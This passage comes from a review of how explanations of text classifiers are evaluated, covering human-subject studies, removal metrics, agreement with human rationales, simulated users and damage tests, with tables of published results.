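| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

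Grad-CAM-Text uses gradients to find the phrases that mattered most, and the decision trees are simpler models trained to imitate the classifier. LIME was clearly best at conveying the classifier's label in the second task, but in the third it was no better than random words at helping people find the true label. Only the third task measures human decision accuracy, so a developer who wanted to improve that accuracy would have made a poor choice by relying on the second task's results.

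No method reliably helped people choose the better model. On the product reviews, none differed significantly from random words. On the abstracts, LRP and DeepLIFT phrases helped somewhat when both classifiers were right. People tended to prefer whichever explanation showed more evidence. This hurt the decision trees, which often listed only one or two phrases.

In the third task, most scores are close to zero because people usually accepted the label whatever the explanation showed. When shown random words from the product reviews, they averaged 0.53 if the classifier was right and −0.43 if it was wrong. LRP phrases did best on the abstracts, but mainly by increasing confidence in correct labels. They raised the score from 0.32 with random words to 0.60 when the classifier was right, but only from −0.30 to −0.26 when it was wrong.

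People did catch some errors. The classifier labelled one computer science abstract "physics", and LRP's evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients" and part of the phrase "armed bandit settings". A participant recognised these as computer science terms and confidently chose the right class. Participants could do this because they were students or graduates in technical subjects and knew the terms, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of which words fake hotel reviews contain.

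### Agreement and accuracy in authorship attribution

Readers usually can't see the small differences in frequency that separate authors, so authorship is a hard test for explanations. In *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution*, Alshomary, Ri and colleagues (2024) explained a neural network that judges whether two online posts have the same author. They grouped authors whom the network treated as similar and had language models describe each group's style. Four annotators then read a post and chose which of three other posts had the same author. They did this for 20 items with descriptions of the posts' styles and 20 without.

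Agreement between annotators rose sharply, from a Cohen's kappa of 0.03 without explanations to 0.45 with them. Kappa compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

With three equally likely candidates, two people who guess at random agree a third of the time, so κ is 0. A κ of 0.45 means they agree on about 63% of items. That would happen if each independently found the right author 78% of the time and split their errors evenly. It would also happen if the explanation misled them and each chose the same *wrong* candidate 78% of the time. Kappa is the same in both cases because its formula doesn't include the true answer.

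Alshomary and colleagues also report accuracy, but only for items that the network got right. On those items, the four annotators averaged 57% without explanations and 77% with them. Three improved and one stayed the same. On the 20% of items that the network got wrong, the annotators failed to find the right author with or without explanations. This doesn't prove that the explanations misled them, since they also failed without them. But if those items were spread evenly across the two conditions, including them would lower the averages to about 46% and 62%, both below the network's own accuracy of 80%.

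The individual accuracies are 43%, 71% and 83%, which match 3/7, 5/7 and 5/6, so each may be based on only six or seven items. The result is encouraging for a task this hard, but a few different answers could have changed it considerably.

### Teams that should beat both members

In most such studies, people would have done better to leave the decision to the classifier. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) list eight earlier tasks in which explanations seemed to help, and in every one the model alone was more accurate than the people it assisted. They argue that a team is only worth having if it does better than either the person or the model alone. To do better than the model, people have to correct more errors than they introduce.

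Bansal and colleagues matched the classifier's accuracy to people's. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging the sentiment of beer reviews, judging the sentiment of book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The classifier was right on 84% of the reviews, and workers earned an extra bonus only if they exceeded 90%, so they couldn't earn it just by copying the classifier's labels. Some workers saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this explanation consisted of highlights chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers.

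The teams were more accurate than either member alone, but explanations didn't improve their accuracy further. On beer reviews, unaided workers were right 82% of the time. Workers who saw the label and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME's highlights for the predicted class reached 88%. Hand-picked highlights did no better. This is strong evidence against the measure's usual motivation, because anyone can judge whether a beer review is favourable, so a lack of knowledge among the workers can't explain the result.

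On both the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the predicted class improved decisions when the classifier was right and made them worse when it was wrong, which the average obscures. On the book reviews, it improved decisions by about 5% when the classifier was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that workers learned to be suspicious there because most of the classifier's errors were obvious. They also tried explaining both classes whenever the classifier was unsure. Workers followed its predictions less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve.

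People's opinions of the explanations didn't reflect any of this. On the beer reviews, 70% of workers who saw hand-picked adaptive highlights found the assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the label and confidence, even though both groups were about equally accurate.

### Proxy tasks and stated preferences

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether people's opinions and their performance on simpler tasks predict how well they decide. Participants saw photographs of meals. One group predicted whether a simulated AI system would judge that a meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage. Another group made that judgment themselves, with the system's advice. The explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the system had recognised.

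People who predicted what the system would do preferred and trusted the photographs more. People who made the decision preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, but they recognised the system's errors better with the photographs, so a designer who relied on their preferences would have chosen the less useful explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the tasks demand different amounts of attention, because people have to study a system's explanations to predict it but can ignore them when judging a meal. Simulation accuracy may therefore overestimate how much an explanation will help a busy moderator. The experiment used images and only two kinds of explanation, so it shows that the two tasks can give different results, but not how often they do for text.

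### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that all these results were disappointing because an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer with less effort than solving the task themselves. Their main example is a maze. If a system's answer is only that the maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the system draws the path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

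The same kind of explanation can let people verify an answer in one task but not in another. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence naming Ulm in a trusted source is enough to verify the answer. In a film review, highlighted praise for the special effects doesn't show that the review is positive. The writer may still conclude that the film was terrible, so the reader has to read the rest of the review.

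Fok and Weld classify 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, the person and model together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they didn't. These 21 include Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews and a 2020 study of toxic comments with highlighted words by Carton and colleagues, which is separate from their work on human rationales. In the remaining three, the team did better than either member, but so did teams without explanations. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were public. A fairer test would classify the explanations before anyone measured the decisions.

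If the argument is right, human decision accuracy is a poor measure of faithfulness. Fok and Weld accept this and consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. An explanation that misrepresents the classifier will still help a reader decide if it quotes decisive evidence, and an accurate explanation may lead to a worse decision. For example, a reader who learned that the newsgroup classifier had relied on "Posting" might sensibly reject its label, although in that collection the label would usually have been right.

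The argument implies that highlights will rarely help with classes that lack clear cues, whichever attribution method produces them. For example, a reader can't verify that Hamilton wrote an essay by seeing "upon" highlighted. A written reason that gives the word's count and Hamilton's and Madison's usual rates would be easier to check, because the reader could repeat the counts, but it would still only change the odds that Hamilton was the author.

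### Training people and letting them edit

One reply is that these experiments give people too little chance to learn. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used the same collection of hotel reviews but let people experiment with the classifier. In the training phase, participants guessed the classifier's label for a review, then had three minutes to edit the text to reduce its confidence. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We" and see the effect within seconds. After every two training reviews, they did the same with a test review that had no highlights.

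Highlights from a simple word-weight classifier helped a lot while people could see them. Participants with highlights reversed the classifier's label for 36.7% of the training reviews, compared with 8.2% for those without. On the test reviews, the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%. The group that had trained with highlights did learn something, since they reduced the classifier's confidence on the test reviews by an average of 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the other group. But they predicted its labels correctly only 54.5% of the time, about the same as the other group's 53.1%.

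People's edits were no more effective with LIME or integrated gradients explanations of a BERT classifier than with no explanation. Edits were more effective when Arora and colleagues described the classifier as a whole, by training a word-weight model to imitate BERT and showing participants the words with the largest weights. This suggests that people learn more from a list of cues that hold for many reviews than from highlights in individual reviews.

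Editing solves only part of the verification problem. Someone who removes "my" and sees the confidence fall has verified that the classifier relies on the word, but not that the word is evidence of a fake review. Arora and colleagues asked people to predict and manipulate the classifier, not to judge whether the reviews were fake. The classifiers were right almost 90% of the time, so people who had learned their cues should have become good at judging reviews. But people predicted the simpler classifier's output with about 54% accuracy, which suggests that few had learned its cues.

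People can also learn why a strange cue makes sense. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) asked people whether certain unintuitive words indicated a positive or a negative review. Without help, they were right 50% of the time. Most of the additional explanations improved their answers significantly, but examples did not. "Problems" presumably makes sense as a positive cue once a reader thinks of "no problems". There may be no similar explanation for why one author uses "by" more often than another.

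### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write reasons instead of highlighting words, and early evidence suggests that people find these reasons persuasive. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and Chouhan (2026) had 124 people judge the political bias of US news articles, with GPT-4's classifications and either brief or detailed explanations. The odds that people changed their answer were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones. For example, if 10% had switched after a brief explanation, 25% would have switched after a detailed one.

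Detailed explanations also increased people's confidence and their agreement with GPT-4, even where GPT-4 contradicted the label of the article's publisher. GPT-4 isn't necessarily wrong in these cases, because a left-leaning newspaper can print a neutral article. For a class this subjective, there may be no true label to check people's decisions against, in which case a study can only measure how far people moved towards the model's answer.

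Better evidence comes from outside text classification. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, choosing the questions so that 60% of its answers were right. Each condition had 20 people.

| What people saw with the question | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected |
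|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Unlike Lai and Tan's heatmap, ChatGPT-5's explanations led people both to accept more of its correct answers and to correct more of its wrong ones. This fits the verifiability argument, since a reader can check a written argument about a logic question step by step. However, Fok and Weld had classified Bansal and colleagues' written LSAT explanations as not allowing verification, and Cohen and colleagues used those explanations in their expert condition. The difference may be that Bansal and colleagues deliberately wrote a logical supporting argument for each wrong choice, while a model's argument for a wrong answer may contain a visible flaw.

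People still failed to correct more than half of the model's errors. The experiment also had no unaided group, so it can't show that the team beat people working alone. In Bansal and colleagues' pilot, unaided workers got 67% of a different set of LSAT questions right, which isn't far below 72.5%.

The benefit didn't extend to visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer each puzzle unaided, then after seeing a model's answer, and again after seeing an explanation as well. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer, then stayed about the same at 48.8% with the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation, so measuring confidence alone would have wrongly suggested that the explanation improved people's answers.

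Some researchers are therefore changing what the explanation is about. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares explanations that argue for a fact-checking verdict with ones that describe why the evidence leaves the model uncertain. Others show similar texts instead of reasons. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people classified short biographies with help from a simple word-counting classifier. Seeing similar examples improved their overall performance, but seeing highlighted words did not. Examples may work there because a reader can recognise that two biographies describe the same occupation. Lai and Tan's workers, who saw similar hotel reviews without the classifier's label, had no such knowledge to help them compare the reviews.

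## Whether the measures agree with one another

If all the measures tracked the same quality, they would rank explanations in the same order, and researchers could use whichever was easiest to apply. But an explanation may do well on one measure and badly on another if they track different qualities, and its scores are then hard to interpret without knowing what the explanation is for.

### Two explanations of one classifier

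An idealised example shows how two sound measures can disagree. A classifier sorts 100 newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" by an accidental cue in the message header, and the cue gives the wrong label for 20 of them. Explanation A highlights the cue, while explanation B highlights the words about religion that determine a post's true class. One reader labels the posts using A, and another labels them using B.

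| | Posts where the reader matches the classifier | Posts where the reader gives the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Reader following A | 100 | 80 |
| Reader following B | 80 | 100 |

Simulation accuracy ranks A first, while human decision accuracy ranks B first. Both rankings are correct, because A correctly describes the classifier and B correctly describes the classes. The other measures would also disagree. A would score well on comprehensiveness because removing the cue changes the classifier's output, but B would overlap more with a gold rationale because annotators would mark the words about religion.

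The gap between the two measures is the classifier's error rate. Both readers give the same answers on the 80 posts that the classifier labels correctly, so those posts can't distinguish A from B. If the classifier were right 94% of the time, the gap would be only 6 points, which a study with a few dozen participants could easily miss. Agreement between the measures may therefore mean only that the classifier rarely made mistakes.

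If the classifier mislabels half of the test texts, the gap grows to 50 points. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni chose their texts in this proportion and found that LIME helped people identify the classifier's label but not the true label.

### Removal scores and people's guesses

Measures that concern the same thing ought to agree more closely. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, compared two that both concern the classifier's output, using neural networks trained on film reviews and on newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. The automatic measure deletes the ten highest-ranked words one after another and averages the fall in the predicted label's probability:

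AOPC = (1/11) × the sum, for *k* = 1 to 10, of [*p*(full text) − *p*(text without the top *k* words)]

AOPC ("area over the perturbation curve") is essentially comprehensiveness averaged over rationales of different lengths. For the human measure, crowd workers saw texts with the top 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the classifier's output. Five workers judged each explanation, giving 15,300 guesses in total.

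| Explanation | Reviews: AOPC | Reviews: correct guesses | Posts: AOPC | Posts: correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.008 | 52% | 0.011 | 62% |
| LIME, 500 altered copies | 0.213 | 80% | 0.128 | 74% |
| LIME, 5,000 altered copies | 0.243 | 85% | 0.139 | 76% |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.244 | 87% | 0.142 | 74% |
| Gradient | 0.244 | 85% | 0.142 | 79% |

The averages agree well. On both measures, random words rank last, LIME with 500 copies ranks just above them, and the other three methods are close together.

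The measures agree much less on individual explanations. Nguyen correlated each explanation's AOPC with the share of workers who guessed correctly. On the film reviews, the correlation was about 0.15 when the classifier was right, and 0.29 or 0.37 when it was wrong, depending on the type of error. On the posts, it ranged from −0.16 to 0.34. Most of these correlations are low, though Nguyen calls them moderate. With only five guesses per explanation, the workers' score is noisy, which limits how high the correlation could be. Even so, AOPC seems useful for identifying a poor method but not for judging a single explanation.

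The higher figures for the classifier's errors fit the idealised example. When the classifier is right, workers can often guess its output from the text, whatever words the explanation highlights.

The classifier's confidence also weakens the correlation. Deleting a few words changes a confident prediction less, so its AOPC tends to be lower, but workers find confident predictions easier to guess. Nguyen used a regression to control for confidence and for whether the prediction was right. A higher AOPC was still associated with more correct guesses on the film reviews, but these factors together explained only 13% of the variation.

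In one email from the atheism newsgroup, the highlighted words included "seminary", "thanks" and "proofs". All the highlighted words were more common in posts about Christianity. Deleting only a few words changed the classifier's confident prediction, so the explanation did well on the removal test. But workers guessed "atheism". They had no way of knowing that "thanks" was evidence for Christianity in that collection.

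### Agreement with human marks and faithfulness

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, scored nine versions of common attribution methods on five properties:

- agreement with human rationales
- faithfulness, measured by the classifier's performance as they masked more and more of the highest-scoring words
- how well the word scores reveal the classifier's confidence
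- whether models that process a text similarly get similar explanations
- whether texts that a model processes similarly get similar explanations

They concluded that human agreement and faithfulness are separate properties, because models that scored high on one did not necessarily score high on the other.

Their results also show how closely the nine methods' ranking on human agreement matches their ranking on faithfulness. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, calculated from the published scores. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The CNN is a network that looks for short runs of words.

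| Classifier | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| LSTM | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| CNN | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The same methods usually score well on both properties, so the two are less separate than the conclusion suggests. However, four of the nine methods are variants of the gradient with similar scores, so each correlation rests on fewer than nine independent comparisons. The correlation is also near zero for the CNN on film reviews, which shows that the agreement can disappear when the classifier changes.

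Some methods did well on human agreement and badly on faithfulness, or the reverse. Shapley sampling estimates a word's average effect across many combinations of the other words. For the CNN on tweets, it scored 0.789 for human agreement, compared with 0.573 for random scores, but it was less faithful than random scores (64.7 against 56.5, where lower is better). One version of guided backpropagation, a gradient method, was more faithful than random scores (44.9) but had lower human agreement (0.501).

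The poor faithfulness score for Shapley sampling may come from the test rather than the method. Occlusion ranks words by the effect of blanking out each one, and the test also works by masking words, yet occlusion also did worse than random (61.2). Nguyen's very similar method of deleting one word at a time was among the best on AOPC. Atanasova and colleagues replaced words with a mask token in the test but with zeros in occlusion, and the CNN may have reacted differently to the two.

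### Language models' own explanations

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, added self-explanations to the comparison. They asked four language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to label texts and then pick out the words that supported each label.

The words the models selected agreed moderately with the words people marked in short sentences from English film reviews, with a Cohen's kappa mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. In news articles about forced labour, agreement varied by category. Kappa was 0.27 to 0.41 for physical and sexual violence, which has obvious keywords, but only 0.12 to 0.17 for abuse of vulnerability.

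Brandl and Eberle then masked the chosen words and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Overall, masking the words the model had picked lowered this preference at least as much as masking the words people had marked, especially within the first 10% of words masked. This held even on the long articles, where the two rationales overlapped little. A long article can contain several pieces of evidence for one label, so two quite different rationales can both do well on a removal test while one of them does badly on overlap.

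The attribution methods had less effect at the start. They often gave high scores to the marker that opens a text and to names such as "Reuters" and "CNN", which no annotator would mark as evidence of forced labour. But the models need the opening marker to process the text, so the scores may accurately reflect the computation.

However, the comparison is unfair to the attribution methods. Brandl and Eberle sorted the words in the human and model rationales by how much masking them reduced the model's preference, which is what the test measures, but left the attribution scores in their original order. When they masked the words in the model rationales in random order, the effect was smaller and the sharp early fall disappeared. They also tested only texts that the models had labelled correctly, where explanations of the true label and of the model's label are hardest to tell apart.

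### Simulated users and real ones

Experiments with people are expensive, so a cheaper substitute would be valuable if it ranked explanations as people do. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a model, which they call an agent, on the information that study participants would see. They counted how often it answered the study's question correctly.

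In two of their comparisons, agents and people answered questions about models trained on tabular data, not text. One question was whether raising a particular feature would raise a model's output. The other was whether a model's training data was faulty, with some people's real ages replaced by the average age. About 20 people worked with each kind of explanation. A GAM (generalized additive model) adds up a separate curve for each feature, so users can read the explanation from the curves. The table gives accuracy in percent.

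| Explanation | Raising a feature: agent | Raising a feature: people | Data fault: agent | Data fault: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 48.6 | 67.3 | 40.7 |
| LIME | 94.5 | 69.4 | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| SHAP | 52.5 | 41.4 | 100 | 67.4 |
| GAM | 53.5 | 45.7 | 100 | 64.4 |

The agents correctly identified which explanations would help people most, but even among measures of task performance, the ranking depends on the task. LIME was the best explanation for one question, and SHAP and GAM were better for the other. LIME's coefficients estimate how the output changes when a feature changes, which almost answers the first question directly. A SHAP score shows how much a feature contributed to one prediction, and a positive score doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the output.

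Agents were also far more accurate than people. An agent learns to use whatever information predicts the answer, while people may overlook or misread it. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using agents to choose which explanations to test on people, but not as a substitute for those tests. They also warn that small differences between agents may not appear in people.

Automatic measures can also disagree with each other. The removal metrics had a rank correlation of 0.39 with Pruthi and colleagues' student test, and Hong and Roth's judge disagreed with their student. People's preferences can also disagree with their performance.

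### Useful explanations with unsupported claims

An explanation can help a reader even if most of its claims have no support. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested this on natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes in words a language model's internal activations at a point in a text, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. After an initial stage on example descriptions, training rewards descriptions that produce more accurate reconstructions, so it no longer needs correct explanations to learn from.

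DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model, judged usefulness and support separately. For usefulness, it received only the description and answered questions about the source text, such as what its topic was or which of ten passages came next. For support, it received both the description and the source text, split the description into claims and checked each claim against the text. The table gives the results, in percent, for four autoencoders released by Anthropic.

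| Model explained | Questions about the text answered correctly | Next passage chosen correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 |

Guessing would find the next passage only 10% of the time, so the descriptions were very informative even though at least three-quarters of their claims had no support. One example suggests how this is possible. The source text gave the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart. The description correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but it made up names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. A reader could recognise the topic from it and still believe a false name.

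A free-text rationale for a film review might likewise claim that the reviewer found the acting wooden and left early. Someone reading the rationale would correctly guess "negative" even if the review mentioned neither.

Lek and colleagues also trained autoencoders themselves and found that descriptions became more useful and less well supported as training continued. To check that the extra usefulness came from details of the particular text, they paired texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" and asked who lent the book. They then calculated:

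separation = log [*p*(right answer, given the matching description) / *p*(right answer, given the other text's description)]

The average separation rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 at the start to between 1.2 and 2.4 early in training. On a typical question, the matching description therefore went from making the right answer about 2 to 3 times as probable as the other description did to making it about 3 to 11 times as probable. The descriptions contained more correct information about who did what, but also more unsupported claims, because the reward depends only on rebuilding the activations.

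Changing the reward reduced unsupported claims without making the descriptions much less useful. The new reward favors descriptions that narrow down the whole range of possible activations, not just those that predict one. For Gemma-3-12B, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 77.8% to 60.8%. Accuracy on questions about the text hardly changed (84.2% and 83.8%), and accuracy on the next passage stayed at 96.2%. A reader who saw only those two usefulness scores would have missed the difference between the two versions.

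A claim that appears nowhere in the source text could still describe the activations faithfully, because activations may represent what the model expects to come next. The study also relied on one language model for every judgment. Explanations of a classifier's label are usually shorter than these descriptions and probably leave less room for invented claims.

### Damaging an explanation to test the measure

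To test a measure without gold rationales, researchers can damage explanations and check whether the score falls. Nguyen did this with gradient explanations of film review classifications, replacing some of the ten highlighted words with random ones. The percentages below combine the published results for correct and incorrect predictions.

| Words replaced | AOPC | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
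| 0 of 10 | 0.26 | 86% |
| 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 4 of 10 | 0.15 | 76% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.09 | 74% |
| 8 of 10 | 0.04 | 65% |

Both scores fall at every step, so both measures detect this kind of damage.

Researchers can also replace the trained classifier with an untrained one, as Atanasova and colleagues did when they measured how well attributions agreed with human marks. On film reviews, the gradient norm's agreement was 0.188 for the trained BERT but 0.078 for the untrained one, about the same as for random scores. For the LSTM, it was 0.108 with training and 0.106 without, so agreement with people is almost no evidence of what that LSTM had learned.

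Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned the idea into a systematic test of 18 metrics. A neuron explanation is a short description, such as "pets", of the inputs that activate one unit of a network. In their example, a neuron responds to pictures of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not to pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the description, and precision is the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron.

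| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection-over-union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives a perfect score to "animal", which is too broad, and precision gives one to "dog", which is too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng check each measure for these faults by damaging the list of inputs that fit a correct description. One test removes a random half of the list, and the other doubles its length by adding random inputs. The table shows how often each score fell noticeably on real neurons.

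| Metric | After removing half | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

A metric passed if its score fell more than 90% of the time in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ones. Only five passed: F1, intersection-over-union, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. A common way of evaluating neuron explanations, showing raters only the inputs that activate the neuron most, fails because it amounts to measuring recall.

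Most failures occur with rare concepts. Suppose a neuron responds to 5 of 10,000 texts, and a description covers those 5 plus 5 others. The description's accuracy is 99.95%, but its intersection-over-union is only 0.5. The same problem could affect a measure of text rationales that gives credit for every unmarked word, since most words in a long review are unmarked.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing the damage tests as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes, for example, but is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. They also scored each metric on how well it separated correct from incorrect descriptions of neurons whose function they knew, with 1 as a perfect score. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88. F1 scored 0.81, barely above precision at 0.80, even though precision had failed the damage tests.

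A damage test also can't show which quality a measure tracks. In the example with 100 posts, suppose random words replace explanations A and B, and the reader has to guess between two equally common classes. Simulation accuracy would fall from 100 to about 50 for A and from 80 to about 50 for B. Decision accuracy would fall from 80 to 50 for A and from 100 to 50 for B. Both measures pass the test, but they rank A and B in opposite orders.

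Replacing A with B is more informative, because simulation accuracy then falls from 100 to 80 while decision accuracy rises from 80 to 100. A measure of faithfulness should fall, since B describes this classifier less accurately than A does, even though it describes the classes better. Researchers can run this test only if they already know which cue the classifier follows, for example because they planted it.
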